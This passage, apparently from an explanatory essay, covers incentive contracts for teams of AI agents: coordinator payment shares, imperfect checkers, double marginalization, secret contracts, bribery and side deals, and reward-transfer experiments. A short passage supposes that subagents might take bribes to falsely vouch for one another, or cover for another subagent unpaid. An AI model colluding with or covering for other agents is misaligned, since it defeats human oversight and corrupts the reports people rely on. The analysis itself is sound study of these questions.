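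Sreenivas and Larson set the larger models' token costs themselves, mostly so that a switch would occur, and they assumed the padding and secret swaps that the contract is meant to prevent. In a smaller test, they replaced the learning algorithm with three language models that made the choices. All three picked the larger model more often as the share grew, but two of them often picked it when the smaller one would have paid better, and all three used too few tokens.

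### When the result itself is false

A share contract depends on measuring quality, which is easy for a maths problem with a known answer and harder for a research report. In the running example, a successful report is worth 100 and a failed one nothing. Suppose a checker passes some failed reports, perhaps because their citations look convincing. A subagent then loses less by idling, so the coordinator has to promise it more, and also pay for the failed reports that pass. If the checker passes a fraction φ of failed reports, each subagent needs 25/(1 − φ) for every report that passes.

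| Failed reports that pass | Payment to each subagent when a report passes | Coordinator keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 45 |
| 10% | 27.8 | 39.4 |
| 20% | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| 33.3% | 37.5 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | −5 |

If more than a third of failed reports pass, the coordinator does better to pay nothing and put up with careless work.

Rejecting good reports by mistake does much less harm than accepting bad ones. If the checker rejects half of the successful reports at random, the coordinator must pay each subagent 50 when a report passes, but it pays half as often. It can still use the rejected reports, and keeps 45 on average, as before. The coordinator should therefore prefer a strict checker to a lenient one, provided the subagents can bear the risk and trust that the rejections are honest.

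The coordinator can save on checks in the same way. Sreenivas and Larson find that a fixed cost of checking affects whether the contract is worth offering, but not the best share. Suppose a check costs 20 because another agent has to repeat both searches. Checking every report would leave the coordinator 25, just 5 more than if it paid no one. If it instead checked half the reports at random and paid each subagent 50 only when a checked report proved successful, the subagents' average pay would stay the same and the coordinator would keep 35. It can't check much less often, because below half it would have to pay more for a successful report than the report is worth. The subagents also need assurance that reports are chosen at random, since the coordinator saves 100 whenever it leaves a successful one unchecked.

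The savings matter only if the checker can catch a bad report. A judge that sees little of the evidence, like the one in LEAD-RL, might miss it. A checker built on the same model as the subagents may make the same mistakes. If the checker has costs of its own, it may also approve reports without reading them, and wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections. The coordinator could slip in reports it knows are bad and withhold the checker's fee if it approves them, but this tests only for the kinds of fakery the coordinator has already thought of.

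## What changes when the coordinator, not the human, does the paying?

So far, whoever paid the subagents also owned the report. But a coordinator usually works for a human, who pays it for the report. The coordinator then pays the subagents and keeps the rest. Sreenivas and Larson expect AI systems to increasingly delegate work to one another in open markets, which would make such chains of payment common. These chains are expensive because each payer keeps part of the value.

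Suppose the human gives the coordinator a fraction b of the report's value. As before, a successful report is worth 100, effort costs 10 and nobody can see who worked, so each subagent needs a quarter of the value if both are to work, and one working alone needs a third. The coordinator therefore keeps an average of

- (b − 0.5) × 90 if it hires both,
- (b − 1/3) × 50 if it hires one,
- b × 20 if it hires neither.

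Hiring both is the coordinator's best choice only if b is at least 0.708.

| What the human offers | Who works | Human keeps | Coordinator keeps | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 55.6% to the coordinator | One | 22.2 | 11.1 | 40 |
| 70.8% to the coordinator | Both | 26.25 | 18.75 | 70 |
| 25% directly to each subagent | Both | 45 | – | 70 |

The human keeps 26.25 instead of 45. The other 18.75 goes to the coordinator, which could earn the same amount at that share by hiring one subagent and keeping the savings, so the human has to pay it not to do this.

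With a cost of 10, the coordinator only takes money from the human, but with a cost of 12, it stops the work altogether. The human could still keep 36 by paying both subagents directly. To get both hired through the coordinator, the human would have to give it 85 per cent and would keep only 13.5. Getting one hired would take 66.7 per cent and leave the human 16.7. The human does better to pay nothing and keep 20, so the surplus falls from 66 to 20.

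Economists call this problem double marginalization and first studied it in manufacturers that sell through retailers. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measures it for crowdsourcing platforms. In its example, a task succeeds half the time and is worth 4 if it does, and two workers have private costs between 0 and 1. An employer hiring directly would always hire one of them and would keep 1.33 on average. If the employer has to go through a platform, its best offer is to give the platform 42.3 per cent of the task's value. The platform then hires nobody a third of the time, because both workers cost too much, and the employer keeps 0.77 on average.

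Bai and colleagues also find that competition reduces the loss. Under a common assumption about how costs vary, an employer with direct access to the workers earns at most about three times what it would through the platform, and the gap disappears as the number of workers grows. A coordinator that can choose among many similar subagents should therefore cause a smaller loss than one that depends on two.

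A human can avoid the problem by using a coordinator that doesn't keep what it saves. *AOrchestra* (2026) trains a coordinator to maximize performance minus λ times the cost of the run, which may include tokens, tool calls, delay and money. If value and cost are in the same unit and λ is 1, the coordinator in the running example hires both subagents, as the human would. If λ is above about 1.41, it hires fewer, as it would with a share below 70.8 per cent. But to set λ, the human or a developer working for them has to control the coordinator's training, and a human who rents a coordinator from another company doesn't.

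### Charging the coordinator in advance

The human can also recover the 45 by charging the coordinator 18.75 in advance for its 70.8 per cent share. The coordinator then breaks even on average, gaining 2.1 if the report succeeds and losing 18.75 if it fails. As with fees paid by subagents, this works only if the coordinator can bear the loss, and a program with only the human's budget can't.

Delegation is lossless when the human principal does as well as they could by contracting with every agent directly, though they may still have to pay rents to agents with private information. The best-known results on lossless delegation concern hidden costs rather than hidden effort. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) finds that delegation can be lossless if the principal can monitor each agent's contribution well enough and the parties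 sign their contracts in the right order. *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) extends the result to larger hierarchies, provided that contracts are made from the top down, subcontract outcomes are observable and there is no limited liability.

To see what each condition does, suppose half a report is worth 40 to the human and costs a subagent either 10 or 18 to write, with equal probability.

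The coordinator has to sign with the human before it talks to the subagent. At that point neither of them knows the subagent's cost, so the coordinator will accept a fixed price of 14, the average cost. If it could talk to the subagent first, it would refuse 14 whenever it learned that the cost was 18. The human would then have to offer 18 every time to be sure of getting the work done, and the coordinator would keep an average of 4.

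At a price of 14, the coordinator loses 4 when the subagent's cost turns out to be 18. If limited liability means the coordinator can't bear that loss, the human again has to offer 18, even if everyone signs in the right order. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) adds that an intermediary's risk aversion causes a similar problem.

The condition that subcontract outcomes be observable matters when the coordinator can do the work itself. Suppose the work would cost the coordinator 20 and is equally likely to cost the subagent 10 or 18, but the coordinator doesn't know which. The subagent would always accept an offer of 18. But if the coordinator offers 10 and does the work itself whenever the subagent refuses, it spends only 15 on average. It therefore prefers to offer 10, and half the time it spends 20 on work the subagent would have done for 18.

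The human also dislikes this arrangement when the coordinator's own cost is unknown to the human, because the more work the coordinator does itself, the more it can earn by exaggerating that cost. If the human paid the coordinator a bonus of 6 whenever the subagent did the work, the coordinator would be willing to offer the subagent 18, and the human could recover the expected bonus from the coordinator in advance. This works only if the human can see who did the work or what the subagent was paid. Otherwise, the coordinator could do the work itself and still claim the bonus. Mookherjee notes that the human doesn't need this information when one agent's work can't replace another's.

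In Mookherjee and Reichelstein's model of larger hierarchies, each manager is paid according to the value its department produces minus what it spends on the work. Contracts go down the hierarchy, cost reports go up, and production targets then go down. Each manager combines its subordinates' costs into one figure, so nobody at the top needs to know them all. A coordinator whose subagents hire their own subagents could use the same system, provided the work divides into parts whose costs can be summarized this way.

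Mookherjee thinks these conditions suit large contractors better than individual managers, who often can't bear large losses. The results explain only why delegation may do no harm. If communication is free, the human can copy the coordinator's contracts and offer them directly. But delegation can be strictly better when agents can't tell the human everything they know. Mookherjee describes a model in which this happens if the three conditions hold and costs have a particular form, though the model compares delegation with only some kinds of direct contracting. For a human who can't read a hundred transcripts, this seems a better reason to use a coordinator than the lossless results.

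### What an offer reveals

Instead of charging the coordinator, the human can restrict the contracts it may offer. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) works out what this can achieve when the coordinator and the subagent each have private information and the human can't talk to the subagent.

They find that the scheme has to meet a different standard of honesty for the coordinator than for the subagent. For the coordinator, following the scheme and using its information as intended only has to be best on average, given what it expects of the subagent. The subagent must be willing to take part and choose honestly even if it learns everything the coordinator knows. If the human dealt with both directly, the weaker standard would be enough for both. The human's loss from delegating is whatever it gives up to meet the stronger standard.

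The subagent needs the stronger standard because the coordinator's offer may reveal what the coordinator knows. Suppose a subagent's work costs it 18, and only the coordinator knows whether the task is valuable. The human would like to pay 24 for a valuable task and 12 for any other. If both kinds are equally common, a subagent that committed before seeing the offer would accept, since the average payment of 18 covers its cost. But if the coordinator makes the offer first, a subagent offered 12 knows the task isn't valuable and refuses, since 12 is less than its cost.

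In this case the human can pay 18 for every task at the same average cost, so delegation loses nothing. Sometimes no such rearrangement is possible. Thereze and Vaidya consider two parties that own an asset together and want to give it to whichever values it more. A central scheme can always do this without a subsidy if their ownership shares are similar enough, but no scheme can if one of the two has to make the offers, however they divide the ownership. Delegation again loses nothing if neither party owns the asset at the start.

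They also suggest that if a purchasing department knows how useful a purchase would be but cares too little about its cost, the organization should let it spend as it likes below a cap. A human could set a similar limit for a coordinator that uses tokens too freely, and software could enforce it.

### When subagents can't see each other's contracts

The coordinator with a 70.8 per cent share hires both subagents only if they can see each other's contracts. If the contracts are secret, it can offer subagent A a quarter of the value, tell A that B gets the same, and pay B nothing. A works because it believes B is working. The coordinator keeps (0.708 − 0.25) × 50, or about 22.9, which is more than the 18.75 it would get by paying B the same share as A.

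A subagent that understands this won't believe the coordinator. A quarter share isn't enough for A if B idles, so A refuses to work for it. To make the promise believable, the human would have to give the coordinator at least 81.25 per cent of the value, which would leave the human with less than 17. The human does better by offering 55.6 per cent, getting one subagent's work and keeping 22.2. Secrecy therefore lowers the surplus from 70 to 40, even though the coordinator never cheats anyone.

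(The secret offers of Halac and colleagues avoid this problem only because the subagents trust the coordinator to draw them at random.)

*Providing Incentives with Private Contracts* (Buffa, Liu and White, 2022) studies teams whose members' efforts reinforce one another but who can't see each other's contracts. Members expect the payer to promise their colleagues good pay and then quietly cut it, so pay and effort are both lower than if everyone could read the contracts.

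The proposed remedy is to make one member the team leader and let it pay the others. The leader knows the others' incentives to work because it wrote their contracts. In the running example, the human could give subagent A a share of the value and let A hire B for a quarter of the value. A could also work alone and keep its whole share, so it hires B only if that share is at least 56.25 per cent. The human then keeps 39.4. B can't see A's contract, but it can infer from the offer that A intends to work too, since A would otherwise have no reason to pay for B's help.

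A now gets 31.25 per cent of the value, while 25 per cent would have been enough if the human had paid both subagents directly. Buffa and colleagues emphasize this drawback. In an earlier version of their paper, *Private Compensation and Organizational Design* (Buffa, Liu and White, 2021), they write that the leader "takes too much of the compensation budget".

The share of the budget that the leader keeps depends on the colleague's skill, α, which is the percentage by which 1 per cent more effort raises the chance of success. If an unexpected offer doesn't change the colleague's view of the leader's effort, the model implies that the leader keeps 1 − α/2 of the budget, which is 75 per cent when α is 0.5 and 55 per cent when it is 0.9. A leader that depends heavily on a skilled colleague has more reason to pay it well.

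Buffa and colleagues therefore recommend a team leader only when the members are skilled enough and similar enough, and they would put the more skilled member in charge. At Credit Suisse, their example of pay set in stages, the board fixed a bonus pool, the chief executive's team divided it among divisions, and lower-level managers divided it again. They also find that a leader can be worthwhile even if the number of contracts the members can see doesn't increase, because having a leader may move pay toward the member whose effort matters more.

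Sanchez and Hortala-Vallve (2005), in *Hierarchic contracting*, make a stronger claim for leaders. In their model the agents dislike risk and everyone can see the contracts, yet the principal always earns more by letting one agent hire the other. When the agents' aversion to risk multiplied by the project's variance equals 1, the principal's profit rises from 50% to 69% of the most it could earn if it could see their effort. This happens because the leader's effort raises the colleague's average pay, so the colleague accepts a lower fixed wage, which benefits the leader.

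But this assumes that the leader chooses its effort before writing the contract. If it chose afterwards, the wage would already be fixed and the leader would consider only its own share of the output. The advantage also disappears for agents that are indifferent to risk, as AI agents trained to maximize their average reward would be.

### Bribes

A coordinator is more useful if it can see things the human can't. Suppose it can tell from the subagents' logs who worked. The human could then pay the subagents directly and ask the coordinator only for that information. If a subagent gets 11.1 for a successful report whenever the coordinator confirms that it worked, its average pay covers its effort and the human keeps 70, minus the coordinator's charge for reading the logs.

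This fails if a subagent can bribe the coordinator. A subagent that idles while its colleague works can still expect 5.6 if the coordinator vouches for it, so it can offer the coordinator part of that. Asking the subagents about each other may not help, because if both idle and vouch for each other, each can expect 2.2, compared with 0 after costs if both work. Their false reports match, so the human can't expose them by comparing the two.

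Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, made such coalitions a central concern in the theory of organizations and argues that they can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying a supervisor to misreport what it found from paying it in advance not to look. The second kind would be harder to detect in a team of language models, because a coordinator that never opened the logs would have no findings to misreport.

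The human can reduce the danger by letting the coordinator pay the subagents. Suppose the human gives the coordinator 28.6 per cent of the report's value and lets it keep what it doesn't spend. The coordinator pays the subagents 20 in total on average and keeps 5.7, so it still prefers hiring both to hiring only one. It would now lose income if it overlooked an idle subagent. The human keeps 64.3, which is 5.7 less than with an honest reporter but much more than the 45 it could get if no one saw the work.

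Mookherjee describes a similar result for hidden costs. If an intermediary knows everything the workers know and can collude with them, the human loses nothing by letting it set their pay. If the intermediary knows only part of it, the result depends on the model, and in some models the human should keep control. The workers can then deal with the human instead, which stops the intermediary from pushing their pay too low.

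#### Which subagent should be in charge?

Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, ask the same question about an architect and a builder. The builder can tell from the blueprint whether the architect worked hard, but nobody can see how hard the builder works. The client could ask the builder to report a careless architect. But if the builder's pay doesn't depend on the report, even a small bribe from the architect can keep the builder quiet.

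In the running example, suppose subagent A does the research, B writes it up, and B can see how careful the research was. If B couldn't be bribed, the human could pay A 11.1 and B 25 for a successful report, with A's pay depending on what B says about the research. B needs the larger sum because nobody can check its work. The human would keep 57.5.

The coordinator can get the same result without asking for reports by making B the general contractor, paying it 36.1 for a successful report and letting it hire A. B pays A 11.1 for careful research and keeps 25. After its own costs, B earns 12.5 on average, compared with 8.1 if it worked alone.

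| Who pays the subagents | What the payer can see | Human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Only the result | 26.25 |
| Subagent A, which also works | Only the result, besides its own effort | 39.4 |
| Human | Only the result | 45 |
| Subagent B, which also works | A's effort, besides its own | 57.5 |
| Coordinator | Both subagents' effort | 64.3 |

If the contracts are public and nobody pays the human in advance, both subagents work in every row and the surplus is always 70. The human loses money by using an intermediary that sees no more than the human does, but an intermediary that sees the work can save the human more than it keeps.

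Putting the better-informed agent in charge isn't always right. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the client doesn't give the builder the project's full value, so a builder in charge may skimp on an architect whose work is expensive and adds little. In some of these cases the architect should be in charge, because good plans make the builder easier to motivate and the architect can keep some of the savings. In other cases the client should pay both.

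The client could make bribery harder by paying secret wages that are sometimes zero, so that an agent that promised a bribe can claim that it received no wage. But a court might not enforce random wages. The client could also keep the reports secret, so that nobody can prove who informed on whom. This fails if the client is itself willing to collude, since it could persuade one agent to accuse the other and avoid paying the other's wage.

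All these schemes concern agents that respond to money. A subagent that behaved as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Malenfant's game might take a bribe if its instructions told it to count the payment. One that behaved like Fable 5 might refuse, or might cover for another subagent without being paid.

### Side contracts that help the human

Agents that can see one another's effort may also use side payments to keep each other working. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, and Itoh (1993) are among the main sources for this idea. According to Sanchez and Hortala-Vallve's summary of Itoh, the principal is always better off if agents can write contracts on the efforts they observe, because the agents monitor each other and the principal can give them the same incentives with less risk.

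In the running example, the human gains even though risk doesn't matter. Suppose each subagent agrees to hand over its pay if it idles while the other works. Together they then compare the cost of both working, 20, with their share of the 70 that this adds to the report's average value. A combined share of 28.6 per cent is therefore enough to get both to work, instead of 50 per cent, and the human keeps 64.3 on average. The human doesn't need to see who worked, since the subagents enforce the agreement themselves.

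Such agreements help when the subagents' pay depends on a test they can't fake, because they can then earn more together only by improving the report. But if their pay depends on what they say about each other, they can earn more by lying. The human should therefore pay for results rather than testimony, especially when the subagents can make enforceable deals.

The effect of side deals also depends on whether the subagents' work is complementary or interchangeable. Mookherjee reports that when suppliers have private costs, merging them can help a buyer who needs both products in fixed proportions. A merged supplier takes into account that a high price for one product also reduces demand for the other. If either supplier could replace the other, merging them removes the competition that kept their prices down. A human should therefore worry more about side deals between two subagents that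 could each do the whole search than between one that searches and one that writes.

*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) studies contracts that, like Winter's, make some agents work regardless of what the others do and let the rest rely on them. It shows that the principal can minimize its payments with a hierarchy in which agents monitor only those below them. In an AI team, one subagent could check another without being checked in return.

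### Can the others see the payments?

Side deals are easier to deter when the other agents can see who paid whom. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a firm that buys goods worth 10 in each period from two suppliers with no costs. Either supplier could meet the whole demand, so in a single period the firm can make them compete and keep all 10. Over many periods, the three might agree that the firm gets 4 and each supplier gets 3.

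The firm and one supplier could break this agreement by cutting out the other and splitting the 10 between them. Suppose each party values a payoff in the next period at two-thirds of the same payoff now. If everyone can see the payments, the following rule stops such a deal:

1. If the firm gets at least 4 from the deal, it keeps all 10 in every later period. The supplier gets at most 6 now and nothing afterwards, which is worth the same to it as 2 in every period. It does better to refuse and keep its 3.
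2. If the firm gets less than 4, the old agreement continues. The firm has lost money now and gains nothing later, so it refuses.

If the payments are secret, the rule can't depend on how the firm and the supplier split the money. Suppose any side deal ends the agreement and leaves the firm with all 10 from then on. The firm can give the supplier the full 10 in the first period, which is worth 3.3 per period to the supplier. The firm then gets 10 in every later period, which is worth 6.7 per period to the firm. Both do better than under the agreement, so they break it.

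Ali and Liu prove a general result: if agents are patient enough and all payments are public, threats about the future can support any feasible division that gives each agent more than it could secure alone. A group that can secretly pay its members acts as a single party, so no scheme can push its total payoff below what its members could secure together.

This doesn't mean that a human should always make payments public. In the example, the suppliers use public payments to keep their prices up at the buyer's expense. Subagents that can see one another's fees might do the same to a coordinator, or to the human behind it. The human could instead keep a log of payments that the subagents can't read, and use it to punish the one that gained most from a side deal. This would work only if that subagent, or the company that supplies it, wants to be hired again.

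## Have transfers made learning agents cooperate in experiments?

The schemes described so far assume that agents can work out their best response to an offer. Learning agents have to find it by trial and error, so even a well-designed payment might fail to change what they do. In simulations, payments have usually led learning agents to cooperate, but mostly in small games where the payer could see everyone's actions.

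### Programs that trade

In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland proposed the bucket brigade, which divides credit among the simple rules that make up a program by having them pay one another. Rules bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to whichever rule acted before it. Only the rule active when a reward arrives collects it directly. Suppose the last of three rules collects 90, after paying 60 to the second, which had paid 35 to the first. The last rule profits by 30, the second by 25 and the first by 35, so the first rule is rewarded for setting up a later success.

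Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, was a market in which programs bought the right to act and disappeared if they went broke. Baum insisted that trades should neither create nor destroy money. If trades could create money, two programs might grow rich by paying each other for nothing, and wealth would no longer indicate useful work.

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Michael Chang and colleagues revived the idea with modern learning methods. The parts of a system bid for each turn in a second-price auction and learn from experience what a turn is worth to them. Under this auction, the best plan for the whole system is an equilibrium among parts that each pursue their own profit.

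One developer builds all the parts of such a system, so its internal market is another way to assign credit. Later experiments studied payments between agents with separate rewards.

### A principal that learns what to pay

Many tasks take several steps, and what an agent does now affects what it can earn later. Ivanov and colleagues therefore let a principal offer a new contract in every state of a task, listing a payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The outcome determines both the payment and the next state.

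In their illustration, effort costs the agent 0.8 and brings a good outcome 90 per cent of the time, while idling costs nothing and brings one 10 per cent of the time. A good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays b for a good outcome, effort is worthwhile for the agent when 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. At b = 1, the principal keeps 0.50 on average, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing.

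When there are more steps, the best contracts depend on how the agent will respond, and the agent's best response depends on later contracts. The method alternates between the two problems:

1. It holds the principal's plan fixed and finds the agent's best response to any contract in each state.
2. It holds those responses fixed and finds the principal's best contracts.
3. It repeats both steps until the contracts stop changing.

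The early rounds settle the contracts for the end of the task, and later rounds settle those for progressively earlier steps. A task with T steps needs at most T + 1 rounds. Each round brings the principal's estimates of its future earnings closer to their final values, so a developer who stops early still has a partly correct plan.

For each action a\* that the principal might want, a linear program (a standard type of optimization problem) finds the cheapest contract:

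minimize E[b(o) | a\*]

subject to E[b(o) | a\*] + Q(a\*) ≥ E[b(o) | a] + Q(a) for every action a, with no negative payments.

Q(a) is everything the agent expects from action a except the immediate payment, including the action's cost and all later earnings. This is the usual incentive compatibility condition with future payoffs added. The principal compares the cheapest contract for each action and chooses the action that leaves it with the most.

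The solution excludes empty threats. Suppose the illustration has two steps, and in each the agent earns a rent of 0.1 from a contract that pays 1. The principal could threaten to offer nothing in the second step after a bad outcome in the first. The agent would then have an extra 0.1 to lose, so a first payment of 0.9 would be enough to motivate effort. But after a bad outcome, the principal would do better to pay for effort again, and an agent that foresees this wouldn't believe the threat.

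Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on random projects with 1,023 states, using neural networks to estimate the long-run value of each action. Against agents that responded perfectly, the trained principal earned about 2 per cent less than the maximum possible. It chose the right action to pay for in only about 90 per cent of states, but it probably erred in states that came up rarely or mattered little.

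The principal couldn't see the agent's effort in this test, just as a coordinator can't see a subagent's. But during training, the principal solved the linear program using the agent's value estimates, which a coordinator can't get from a subagent it rents.

#### The Coin Game

Their larger experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a 7×7 grid for 50 steps. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for one of the other color. The pair earns the most points if each leaves the other's coins alone, but players that learn selfishly take those coins too.

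The setup was more favorable than the single-agent one because the principal could see every move and gave each unit of payment only a tenth of the weight of a unit of the players' earnings.

The payments had to make cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Ivanov and colleagues explain why with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Paying each player 1 when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, and learning agents might settle there. The principal therefore also promises 2 to a player that cooperates alone, matching the 2 it would get by defecting. As in k-implementation, the principal doesn't have to pay this 2 once both players cooperate.

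In training, the players earned as much as fully cooperative ones would, and the payments came to just over 30 per cent of those earnings. The researchers then trained new players from scratch under the finished payment plan. Earnings and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the new players followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. A simpler scheme that spent the same budget by paying out a fixed proportion of the players' earnings did much worse, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

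The method worked less well on a smaller 3×3 grid. In training, payments of about 30 per cent again appeared to be enough, but the new players fell short of the best total and found ways to earn 5 to 10 per cent more than they would by following the recommendations. They reached the best total only after the principal raised its payments by 10 per cent of their earnings. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortcut in training, the assumption that a player either always follows or always ignores the recommendations. A coordinator would probably be wise to add a margin to the smallest payment it calculates to be sufficient.

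The payments were a subsidy from outside, so the experiment doesn't test whether a coordinator would make them out of its own reward.

### Paying out of one's own reward

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents transfer reward to each other through contracts. One agent proposes a contract that sets the transfers according to what the agents do, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the transfers happen automatically for the rest of the game, but the agents still choose their own actions.

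In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. If a contract makes each defector pay its partner 1.5, both agents lose 1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, and both agents gain by accepting the contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can see everything and write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the largest possible total reward. The proposer takes the whole gain, because it can offer terms that leave the others no better off than they would be without a contract. The proof also requires that only one agent makes proposals. A coordinator that writes all the contracts would meet this requirement. With two or more proposers, the total reward can fall below the maximum,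 as it can when Jackson and Wilkie's players make competing offers.

The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. The researchers designed the contracts, and the agents chose only one number, such as the size of a payment. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the number was how much the other agents together paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 for each step of delay while the cars ahead lost 1, and the ambulance could pay them to let it through.

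Contracts produced the highest possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes, while agents that learned separately without contracts did far worse. In Cleanup, a more complex game, ordinary learning with contracts did worse with four or eight agents than joint training, in which one algorithm controls everyone. The researchers suspected that agents were choosing contracts before they had learned how to behave under them.

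They therefore made the agents practice under random contracts for the first nine-tenths of training and choose contracts only afterwards. In the three more complex games, this nearly always did at least as well as joint training. The exception was the two-agent version of Harvest, a game where apples grow back faster if agents leave other apples nearby. The two agents had so much space that they hardly affected each other, and separate training did best. The new method also did worse than joint training in a simple investment game, where early experience was a good guide to which contracts worked.

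These payments always balanced, but an agent could owe more than it had earned. In Cleanup, for example, an agent could owe money for waste removal before it had eaten any apples. Ivanov and colleagues, by contrast, kept limited liability.

#### Gifts without a contract

In gifting, which Lupu and Precup (2020) studied, agents can give each other reward but promise nothing beforehand. Christoffersen and colleagues found that gifting led to lower total rewards than contracts did in the games with a real conflict of interest. They also cite a proof that gifting can't change the equilibria of a game. Once the partner has acted, a gift only lowers the giver's own reward, so a selfish agent gives nothing, and a partner that expects this has no new reason to help.

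Gifts may still help agents settle on the better of two existing equilibria, and *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* tested gifts in games with such equilibria.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that learning when to give is also hard. In the smallest version of their Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, which lowers its reward by 1, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. If the second agent gave the first 2, both would be better off. But the giver gives up that reward immediately, while the recipient may change its behavior only after many rounds of learning, so giving looks like a loss within a single round.

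Their solution is to train an agent's payments separately from its other actions:

1. The agents play with the current payments, which depend on what each agent sees the others do.
2. The recipients learn from their total reward, including the payments.
3. The agents play again, so that the effect of this learning shows.
4. Each giver adjusts its payments to increase its own reward in the second round, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

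Agents that learned in the ordinary way never earned a positive reward in the Escape Room, while agents with learned transfers consistently found the best outcome. In Cleanup, the agents with transfers came close to the best division of labor. The method requires the giver to know or estimate how the recipients learn, so it is better suited to agents that keep learning together than to language models with fixed weights.

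In this method, the amount the giver loses doesn't have to equal the amount the recipient gains. The designer chooses how heavily to charge for giving, and the charge affects learning only in the part of the agent that decides on payments, not in the part that chooses its other actions.

#### How little is enough?

Agents could instead agree before the game to exchange fixed shares of their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated the smallest exchange that makes cooperation best for each agent whatever the others do. Suppose defecting earns an agent 1, while cooperating earns its partner 3. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner, an agent gains s by defecting and 3(1 − s) by cooperating. Both therefore cooperate if each keeps less than three-quarters of its reward. In the paper's versions of two other standard dilemmas, Chicken and Stag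 Hunt, the limit is two-thirds.

In larger groups, how much of their rewards agents can keep depends on who benefits from whose help. If each agent's cooperation is worth 3 in total to the rest of the group, and each agent divides the rewards it gives up equally among the others, three agents can each keep at most 60 per cent. By the same formula, ten agents could each keep only 25 per cent. But if each agent's cooperation helps just one other agent, and that agent shares its reward only with its helper, everyone can keep 75 per cent however large the group is. Willis and colleagues use a linear program to find transfers like these.

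Their scheme requires observing only rewards, not actions, and the payments always balance. Both features would be useful when effort is hidden. But the agents need rewards of their own to exchange, and the two subagents in the running example have none. To meet the same standard, the coordinator would have to give each of them a third of the report's value and keep only a third. The results are also calculations, so they don't show whether learning agents would accept the exchange or respond to it.

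#### Money that only buys help

In most of these experiments, a payment counts as reward as soon as it arrives. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) instead gave two agents money that was useful only for buying help later. The agents took turns choosing whether to give up 1 so that the other would earn 100. Without money, neither agent helped after 5,000 training episodes of 20 turns each, and both earned nothing.

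In the version with money, each agent started with one coin and could pay it to the other for help. After training, the agents helped each other on every turn, so each gained 1,000 from its partner's help and lost 10 by helping, for a net gain of 990. An agent that never helped could have bought help only once, so an agent's balance is a rough record of how much it has helped.

But in this experiment the contract obliges an agent that has received a coin to help, so the agents had to learn only that spending a coin brings a large benefit. The experiment doesn't test the main difficulty in paying for hidden effort, which is that an agent can take the money and do nothing.

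Lu and colleagues also trained a coordinator that made no payments to subagents. It sent school math questions to one of three language models, and the cost of each attempt counted against its reward. It got 98.2 per cent right at about half the cost of always using the most expensive model, which got 97.1 per cent. The researchers had recorded the models' answers beforehand, so the models could not idle or refuse the work. When subagents cannot do either, a coordinator only has to choose the right one.

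### Contracts between language models

Language models can read a contract and consider its consequences before they act. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them cooperate. Six models played four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. When they played a dilemma once without any added mechanism, all six defected throughout, whether or not they were reasoning models.

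The researchers then added one of four arrangements:

- In repeated play, the same players met again and remembered what had happened.
- In the reputation version, players met new partners but could see how those partners had behaved before.
- A mediator could act for any player that chose to delegate its decision.
- A contract could move payoffs between players according to their actions, with the total unchanged.

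Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among the capable models. Repeated play was much less reliable when partners changed.

The contracts can be simple. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player always gains exactly 1 by defecting, so a contract only needs to make each defector pay its partner slightly more than 1.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. This selection tends to favor defection without any of the arrangements, but it increased cooperation when they were in place. The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs, even when they cooperated. These results are encouraging for a coordinator worried about the effects of owners selecting more profitable subagents, though only where contracts can depend on visible actions, as they did in these games.

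Other language models have cooperated even when it lowered their own payoff. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested a game in which a group must contribute jointly to avoid a collective loss. When scripted partners played so that any contribution would be a loss for the model, every model still contributed something. Two models kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Tewolde and colleagues, who used different games and gave their models selfish goals.

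Even so, a test of payments needs a control condition without them. In one of Malenfant's experiments, Fable 5 often worked without payment. If a subagent would have worked anyway, a coordinator that sees it work after an offer of 11 may wrongly credit the payment.

### When nobody can see who helped

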